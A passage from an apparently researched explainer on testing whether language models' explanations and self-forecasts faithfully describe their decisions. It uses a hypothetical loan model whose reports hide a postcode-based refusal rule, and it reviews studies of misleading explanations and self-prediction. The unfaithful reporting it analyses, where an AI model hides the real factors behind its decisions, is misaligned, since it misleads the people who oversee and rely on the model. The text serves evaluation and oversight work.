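| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 | 81.8 | 34.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 33.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
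| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Every model's explanations reduced the observers' mistakes, by 11 to 37 per cent. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG of all, and size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Many of the latent reasoning models studied so far have about a billion parameters or fewer, the range in which NSG was lowest. A low NSG for one of them could therefore reflect its size as much as its latent reasoning.

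The subject affected the scores more than the model did. Averaged over all 18 models, NSG was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Some models had negative scores on the dilemmas, where observers made about 30 per cent more mistakes with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than without them. Scores were also low on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

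A faithful explanation can still get a low score on a dilemma. GPT-5.2 once explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose one. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help anyone predict the next choice.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation cited mainly her managerial job and didn't mention race or marital status. When the record described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The loan model's postcode rule would produce the same pattern, but here two features changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the switch.

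Such cases do not show that the models were systematically hiding bias. In the income dataset, explanations were about equally likely to be highly misleading whether or not the pair differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the pair differed in radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used medically or economically relevant facts.

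The rate of highly misleading explanations may also overstate the harm. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five observers were wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it. That could happen when the model gave an unusual answer on that run.

### How high the score could go

Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the changed questions many times to find out how much the models' own randomness limited the scores. An ideal observer who always predicted a model's most common answer would achieve an NSG of 77.8 per cent with Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent with Gemma 3 27B.

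The models' actual scores were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Most of the observers' remaining mistakes have some other cause, such as an incomplete explanation or an observer who misapplied a good one.

The bank's testers can work out the same limit from their repeated runs. If the loan model gives its usual decision 95 per cent of the time, the highest possible NSG is (0.95 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 83 per cent. The faithful report's NSG of 67 per cent is then four-fifths of the maximum.

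### Mistakes that belong to the observer

NSG also depends on which errors the observer makes without the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' study, observers expected models to change their answers more often than they did. When a model kept its answer, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a switch 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, the range fell to 12 to 20 per cent. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit, and it is one for anyone trying to predict the model. But an explanation could reduce these errors just by making the original answer seem well supported, even if it didn't describe the model's reasons.

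Suppose the loan model keeps its decision in 80 of another 100 changed applications, and the observer predicts 70 correctly without a report. A report that convinced the observer that nothing could change the decision would raise accuracy to 80 per cent and give an NSG of 33 per cent. The testers should therefore publish the accuracy of always predicting "no change" and check whether the observer exceeds it with the report.

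Hong and Roth found the opposite habit in their model judges, which tended to repeat the target model's original answer. Explanations usually reduced this, especially when the original answer was wrong. Explanations may correct whichever mistake an observer makes, so a score depends on the observer as well as the report.

Stronger observers also have less to gain. The two strongest in Mayne and colleagues' study gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Normalizing with the NSG formula reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. The two strongest observers scored about 23 or 24 per cent and the others 33 to 36 per cent. The five observers largely agreed on which models had the most useful explanations, with a rank agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers can therefore compare reporters fairly if they use the same observers for each,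 but relying on a single observer is risky because some explanations help weak observers and mislead strong ones.

### Comparing the report with an outsider's

A positive NSG doesn't show that the reporter knows anything special about the target model. A competent explanation of a diagnosis will mention the symptoms that usually matter, and most models probably give weight to those symptoms. An observer might find such an explanation useful no matter who wrote it.

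Testers can check this with an outsider's report. They give a different model only the input and the target model's answer, ask it to explain that answer, and calculate NSG with the explanation. In the loan example, an outsider that saw a refused application would probably attribute the refusal to the debts. Its report would score about 13 per cent, the same as the unfaithful report, while the faithful report would score 53 points higher. The unfaithful report has a positive NSG, but this comparison shows that it adds nothing an outsider's report couldn't.

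Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this check. They replaced each model's explanation with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer to the same question. They also excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation, in case observers favour their own family's explanations. The table covers the three best models in each family. The last column is the NSG from other families' explanations divided by the NSG from the models' own.

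| Family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with outsiders' explanations (%) | Advantage (points) | Outsiders' share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 | 92 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family. The differences are small, though none looks like chance. Outsiders' explanations achieved roughly 88 to 95 per cent of the same gain. Without an explanation, observers were wrong on just under 30 per cent of pairs, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG means only about 5 to 12 extra correct predictions per 1,000. Most of the 11 to 37 per cent headline figure therefore measures how useful a sensible explanation is, whoever writes it.

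One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in a junior sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's focused on her low pay and junior post given her age and education. In the changed record, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw that model's own explanation, and wrongly when they saw the other model's.

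### What the advantage means

Mayne and colleagues read the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has access to information about its own decisions that others lack. Some of the advantage could come from the model rereading its written reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models don't reason in writing before they respond, and they still showed a small but clear advantage, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign of introspection.

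Mayne and colleagues give a weaker reading in a footnote to their LessWrong summary, which is that models may have learned facts about their own habits during training. A loan model could have learned that it tends to refuse people from certain postcodes, and could report this without inspecting what it did in a particular case.

The advantage might also arise without self-knowledge. A model that gives length of service a lot of weight will probably mention it when explaining anyone's prediction about an employee, so its explanation matches its own answers because both reflect the same weighting. The explanation would be useful for prediction under any of these readings, but it would describe the run that produced the answer only if it came from introspection.

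The paper also concludes that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The control doesn't support such a strong claim. The outsiders hadn't seen any of the target model's other answers, and each was explaining its own matching answer, not the target's. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of the target's past answers might have closed the gap. At the bank, such an outsider might well notice the postcode pattern.

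Of the five families, Gemma 3 is the closest to a model that reasons silently, and it had the smallest advantage. Including all four Gemma models instead of the best three reduced the advantage to 0.8 points. Gemma is still an imperfect stand-in because it sometimes wrote its explanation before its answer, so the answer could depend on the explanation.

Results for two other models are mixed. With written reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage over GPT-5.2's explanations was 3.4 points, less than at any of its three reasoning levels. GPT-5.2's advantage over Sonnet's explanations was 8.9 points, more than at any of its own levels, though the estimate was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 13.2). The advantage doesn't consistently shrink when models stop reasoning in writing, but there is also no good reason to expect a latent reasoner's reports to beat an outsider's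 by much.

For a closer comparison, testers of a latent reasoner can give the question and answer to a fresh copy of the target model that has no access to the original latent vectors, and ask it to explain the answer. The copy has the same habits, priorities and knowledge of itself as the original. If its reports help the observer as much as the original reports do, then access to the latent steps added nothing useful for prediction to the original reports.

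### A second test of outsiders

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, describes a similar comparison. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini, as the observer, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The comparison used 1,204 pairs of questions, including some questions that the passage didn't answer.

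The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the observer's exact-match accuracy. For the third row, a separate program altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that most affected the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Reasoning written by the other two models (average) | 20.9 | 16.9 | 21.0 |
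| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's own explanation, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Other models' reasoning provided 87 to 94 per cent of the gain that the model's own reasoning provided, almost the same range as in the Mayne study. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* attributes most of the gain to information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

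Some of that information may have been the passage itself. In the paper's formal description, the observer sees the passage, but the prompts in its appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the observer didn't have the passage, an explanation could help just by quoting it. A sentence picked at random from the passage improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points on average, more than the explanations Llama gave after answering did.

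A latent reasoner usually reports after it answers, so the last row is the most relevant, and its gains are small. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gain from explanations Llama wrote after answering was only 1.6 points. Another method trained a smaller model to imitate the target model from its answers and explanations. Training on explanations written after the answer raised the rate at which the smaller model's answers to new questions matched the target's by only 0.5 points for Llama but 4.3 points for Mistral.

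### When the observer may decline to guess

The January 2026 study by Hong and Roth reports much larger gains for explanations written after the answer. Two model judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, predicted answers to changed yes-or-no questions. These explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by an average of 31.5 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 15.6, slightly more than reasoning written before the answer did. The judges may have benefited from general knowledge, which is more useful for these questions than for questions about an unseen passage.

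The scoring rule also inflated the gains. The judges could say they were unable to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction. The table shows a typical set of results, in which the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to questions GPT-4 had written, with GPT-4's written reasoning as the explanation.

| | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 56.6 | 91.4 |
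| Guesses that were right | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| Right predictions among all questions | 47.6 | 80.7 |

Overall accuracy rose by 33 points, mostly because the judge made predictions more often. Its predictions were only 4 points more likely to be right. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to predict, its accuracy would have been about 69 per cent without the explanation and 85 per cent with it. The gain would have been 16 points, about half the published figure. For the loan model, the testers should make the observer predict every decision and rate its confidence in each prediction, so that they can identify the guesses.

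Hong and Roth did this with their 28 human participants. On 700 changed questions, the explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, an NSG of about 5 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. That rise would matter to a bank whose staff read the loan model's reports, because staff who feel more certain may check fewer decisions.

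### How many changed inputs are enough

Even the two-point rise in accuracy may be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that explanations helped people predict the model. If an observer's true accuracy is 80 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 percentage points on 100 cases and about 0.5 on 7,000. At the participants' accuracy, the standard error on 700 questions is about 1.8 points. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 2.6 points, which is more than the gain. The 700 questions were also variants of only 50 originals, so they provide less information than 700 unrelated questions would.

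Testers can get a more precise estimate by comparing the observer's two predictions case by case. Let $b$ be the number of predictions that the report corrected, $c$ the number it spoiled, and $n$ the number of cases. The gain is $(b - c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the June study, the explanations Llama gave after answering corrected 90 of 1,204 predictions and made 51 correct ones wrong. The gain of 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0, was small but probably real.

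In the loan example, the faithful report corrects 20 predictions and makes no correct ones wrong, for a gain of 20 points with a standard error of 4. The unfaithful report corrects at least 6 and makes at least 2 correct ones wrong. Its gain is 4 points with a standard error of at least 2.8, so the testers couldn't be confident that it helped.

Detecting a small advantage over an outsider's report takes far more cases. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases the observer is right after reading one of the two reports and wrong after reading the other. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$. Testers would need 4,000 cases for a one-point difference, which is near the top of the range in Mayne and colleagues' study, to be twice its standard error. With 100 cases, the standard error would be over 3 points.

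Dividing by the observer's initial error rate magnifies the uncertainty. Even with 7,000 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's NSG ran from 32.3 to 37.2 per cent. If an observer were already right on 95 of 100 cases, a single changed prediction would move NSG by 20 points. Tests of latent reasoners could have this problem, because some small latent reasoners keep their answers after nearly every edit. An observer who noticed this would make few mistakes for a report to correct. Adding more observers would reduce the effect of any one observer's quirks, but more cases would still be needed.

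But a few well-chosen cases can be enough to show that a report omits something important. On the 20 postcode changes, the observer gets 18 right with the faithful report and 2 with the unfaithful one, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

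## Predicting the model's later choices

The bank's fourth test uses applications that the loan model has not yet seen. Before the applications arrive, the testers record and lock a forecast of each decision, which they later compare with the model's actual decision. The easiest way to make a report look good is to fit the forecasts to known outcomes, and this test prevents that because the forecasts are locked before the model decides.

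Testers can ask the loan model itself how likely it is to approve a given applicant, or they can ask for a forecast from an observer who has read the model's reports on earlier applicants. In the third test, the observer predicted decisions on altered versions of an application that the report had just explained. Here the applicants are new, so a report helps only if it conveys how the model treats applicants in general.

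### Scoring a forecast

A forecast should be a probability, because a bare "approve" doesn't distinguish near-certainty from a guess. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that an event will occur in case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0.

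Suppose a forecaster says 90 per cent for each of ten cases, and the event occurs in seven. Those seven cases contribute 0.01 each and the other three 0.81 each, so the score is 2.5 / 10, or 0.25. Saying 70 per cent each time would have scored 0.21. The forecaster did no better than someone who said 50 per cent every time, which always scores 0.25.

If the event has a true probability of $q$, a forecaster who states $p$ can expect a score of

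$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so exaggerating never improves the average score.

Saying 70 per cent for every case is a base-rate forecast. It uses the event's overall frequency and nothing about the individual cases, so a useful report has to beat it. Testers can express the improvement as skill:

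$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{base rate}}}$$

The forecaster who said 90 per cent has a skill of 1 − 0.25 / 0.21, or −0.19. One who gave 80 per cent to the seven cases in which the event occurred and 40 per cent to the other three would have a score of 0.076 and a skill of 0.64. In practice, the testers should take the base rate from earlier decisions, since they can't know in advance how often the event will occur in the new ones.

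Suppose the loan model receives 100 new applications. It approves 50 applicants with low debts and unlisted postcodes, and refuses 30 with high debts and another 20 with low debts but listed postcodes. An observer reads one reporter's earlier reports and gives each applicant either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of approval.

| Forecasts based on | Brier score, 20 listed postcodes with low debts | Brier score, other 80 | Brier score, all 100 | Skill |
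|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (50% approved) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unfaithful reports | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Faithful reports | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The unfaithful reports beat the base rate because the model does use debts in its decisions. They fail badly on the 20 applicants the model refused because of their postcodes, so the testers should again publish a separate score for each group.

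*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) applies squared error to a model's statements about its own behaviour. In an example chosen to illustrate failure, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent probability that its code for one problem would call one of a list of built-in functions, but it did so in one of five samples. The paper scores this forecast as $1 - (0.92 - 0.20)^2$, or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Comparing a forecast with a measured rate leaves out the $q(1-q)$ term, but five samples give only a rough rate, with a standard error of 18 percentage points.

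Zeng and colleagues also subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall distribution of the behaviour. Even leading models make simple mistakes about their own behaviour. When an arithmetic problem included a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 switched its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

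### Keeping the forecast away from the choice

A forecast can influence the model's later choice if the model sees it before choosing, just as a report written before the answer can. A correct forecast might then show only that the model followed the forecast.

The testers should therefore sample the later decisions in new conversations, without any memory feature, stored notes or saved latent vectors that could carry the forecast across. The forecaster must not see the decisions either. This separation matters more than the order of events, so it is fair to measure the behaviour first and ask for the forecast afterwards, as researchers often do.

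### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested in *Looking Inward* whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They described a prompt to the model, asked about the answer it would give, and then ran the prompt in a separate context. A model asked for the answer itself could simply answer the prompt, so they asked about a property of the answer, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. They did not let the models write out any reasoning first, which brings the experiment closer to latent reasoning than most.

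Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Any model might learn this much from the examples, so they also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour they tested | Accuracy of its own forecasts (%) | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts (%) |
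|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Although GPT-4o is the more capable model, it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. Self-training also improved the models' probability estimates. In a test with animal names, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points with self-training, but only to 21.3 with training on another model. The improvement from self-training is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answer.

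In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its answer changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour only 35.4 per cent of the time, but they matched the old behaviour even less often, at 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

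Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a response, because a model can't internally generate a long text while computing a single token.

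The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to the bank's concerns, whether hints or challenges from a user would sway Llama's answers. Llama predicted this with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o with 76.5 per cent. The evidence for self-knowledge therefore covers short answers and simple properties, but not what influences a decision.

### What later studies make of the advantage

A model's whole advantage in predicting its own choices may come from resembling itself more than it resembles any other model. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a reply to Binder and colleagues which found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, with no further benefit from being the same model. Lindsey concludes that models have special access to their own learned abstractions, but that the results don't show explicit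 awareness of their own processing.

One of the main positive results supports the same conclusion. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the kinds of input that activate features of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states. A judge compared these descriptions with those from existing interpretability tools. Scores are given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

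| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned version | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its hidden states | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |

The model scored higher than a larger related model and an unrelated one, but two closely related models did just as well. Li, Guo and colleagues found that scores rose with the similarity between the model giving the description and the model being described. They also found that a model was better than other models at predicting what happens when someone alters its activations or deletes part of its input. Their work shows that models can learn to describe hidden states, at least where other tools can supply the correct descriptions for training.

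The results are weaker without such training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models can judge sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In one condition, a model judges a sentence it has just written. In others, it sees only the prompt and the sentence, which may come from itself or from another model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, models predicted their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures.

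A model can also seem to have access to its own internal states when it could be inferring the answer from the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. When the researchers recomputed the labels so that they no longer depended on the input's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. Forecasting questions based on latent vectors need the same checks.

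Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model access that outsiders lack. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its states as its own, and that accurate predictions alone can't show that it does.

The most negative evidence concerns general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often nine models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations, testing three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushed back. They then collected forecasts of these rates and correlated them with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

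| What the forecaster saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (a separate model acting as analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' reports about themselves) |

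Asking a model about itself was never the best way to predict its behaviour. Each model's forecasts correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Averaging the other models' measured behaviour predicted the target model better, with a correlation of 0.53. In some evaluations all the models behaved alike, so there was little to learn about any individual model, but in others nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the model.

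The word "you" changed the level of the forecasts. Where a high rate would be harmful, models forecast a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below the one they forecast for AI agents in general. A uniform shift like this doesn't affect correlation, but the Brier score penalises it, so the bank has good reason to publish both.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible explanation for why their results differ from Binder's. A model produces its answer to one prompt in a single pass through its layers, so training can teach it to read off a property of that answer, but no single pass contains how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. The loan testers should therefore ask "How likely are you to approve this applicant?" about many applicants and calculate the rates themselves, instead of asking the model how often it refuses people from a certain postcode.

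Training could improve such forecasts, but it may also change the behaviour being forecast. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own records, the models' behaviour changed, so each model partly described how it had behaved before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) shows that training can still work with imperfect labels. Qwen3 8B's explanations tracked its current behaviour rather than its original behaviour when at least 70 per cent of the training labels agreed with its current behaviour. At 60 per cent or less, its explanations matched neither.

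Successful training also doesn't prove that a model has special access to itself. Zeng and colleagues improved self-forecasts in three families of models, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. With another pair of models, self-prediction was more accurate than prediction by the other model on one of the tasks.

### Forecasts about behaviour nobody planted

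Many of these studies used exam questions or hints that researchers had added to a prompt. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the method that *Would this change your answer?* introduced in August 2026, looks for unexpected behaviour in prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags something odd that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time.
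3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, again over 30 answers.
4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 answers it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers. The renaming didn't change the calculation, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

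CHIVE turns each experiment into a claim that an edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It labels the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drops everything in between. The gap guards against sampling noise, because the difference between two rates measured over 30 answers each can have a standard error of up to 13 points. False claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. Further filters remove vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that another agent couldn't reproduce.

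The researchers first tested whether reading the target model's activations helps an observer judge these claims. The observer saw the conversation and could consult one of three tools: activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations; natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose; or sparse autoencoders, which break them down into labelled features. The table shows the observer's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the observer rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

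| What the observer had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two clearly made Gemini perform worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause for only three of the 479 true claims analysed. This suggests that such descriptions may be a poor substitute for a latent reasoner's report, although the observers could only read activations, not alter them.

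Training models to make the forecasts themselves worked better. The researchers showed Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B their own conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about edits. Both improved on new investigations, on simulated conversations from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, none of which had appeared in training. On the investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

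The hint results also show why AUROC is not enough. Users stated an opinion about a moral dispute, and the models were asked whether removing that opinion would change their verdict. Before training, Qwen3 8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model said yes in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered, even after training. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than its answers suggest, but anyone relying on those answers would have missed most of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

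Generalizing to new cases did not require special access here either. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to forecast their own behaviour and the other's from the same number of examples, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Li, Guo and colleagues did find such an advantage with the same two models, using planted hints. The CHIVE researchers are not certain why the results differ, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may take more training data to appear when behaviour is more varied.

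Training the models to explain a behaviour in their own words was less successful. The larger model's accuracy in reporting when a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Qwen3 8B, however, began citing the user's opinion as an influence almost indiscriminately, in 84 per cent of the cases where it had mattered and 82 per cent of those where it hadn't. The untrained models' explanations did not help observers judge claims about edits, while the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

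Forecasting may have been easier to learn because a yes-or-no claim already names a possible cause, which the model has to find for itself when it writes an explanation. The loan testers will probably learn more from asking "Would a different postcode change your decision?" than "Why did you refuse?", but only if they think to ask about postcodes.

### A reliable self-description that predicts little

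A model can also describe its general character, for example as cautious or wordy, rather than forecast particular answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether such descriptions match what models do. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to each model 30 times in new conversations. The answers fell into five factors, or groups of traits that vary together.

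The self-descriptions were reliable in three ways. First, items on the same factor agreed with one another. The usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which for $k$ items is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of item $j$ across models and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ the variance of their summed scores. Alpha was at least 0.930 for every factor. Second, the same five factors emerged from each half of the runs. Third, the models' scores were stable across runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

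None of these measures tests whether a model's answers agree across paraphrases. The closest check compared direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The table shows how the models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings.

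| Factor | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with human ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference | 0.974 | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |

Four of the five self-descriptions failed to predict the ratings. The fifth, verbosity, did better, but its interval includes zero, and models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words. The failure on guardedness is the most informative because the raters' scores were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

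With 25 models, the study can't rule out a moderate correlation for any single factor. The average correlation across all five factors was 0.09, with an upper limit of 0.18, which makes a strong general relationship unlikely. The study also compares models with one another, so a model could report its caution relative to others inaccurately and still report accurately which requests make it more cautious.

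On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A bank that used a language model to rate the behaviour might therefore overestimate how well the self-descriptions predict it.

### When the reasoning is latent

None of these studies tested a model that feeds hidden vectors back into itself, but the scoring can be used unchanged on such a model because it needs only forecasts and decisions. The experiments by Binder and colleagues and the main CHIVE tests come closest, since their models wrote no reasoning before answering. However, those models also had no latent steps to report.

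Latent steps might help a model simulate itself, because they give it more computation before it writes. But there might be too few of them. If the loan model needs all six of its latent steps to decide on an applicant, it may have none left to turn a simulated decision into a forecast. Testers who can control the number of steps could have the model forecast its decisions with zero, three and six steps. If accuracy were the same each time, the forecasts would probably not depend on simulation in the latent steps.

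When a model predicts a later decision, the latent steps behind that decision don't exist yet, so it can't read them. It must either simulate the decision or draw on what it has learned about its own habits. As with changed inputs, a correct prediction is therefore only weak evidence about the run that an earlier report described. Comparing the model with a fresh copy can again show whether that run's vectors contribute anything.

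Small latent reasoners' decisions may also vary too little to test a forecaster well. In the study by Jin and colleagues, CODI changed its answer only 3.8 per cent of the time. A constant forecast of that rate would have scored 0.037, so a better forecaster could have improved the score by at most 0.037. Testers should look for a task on which the model's decisions vary more.

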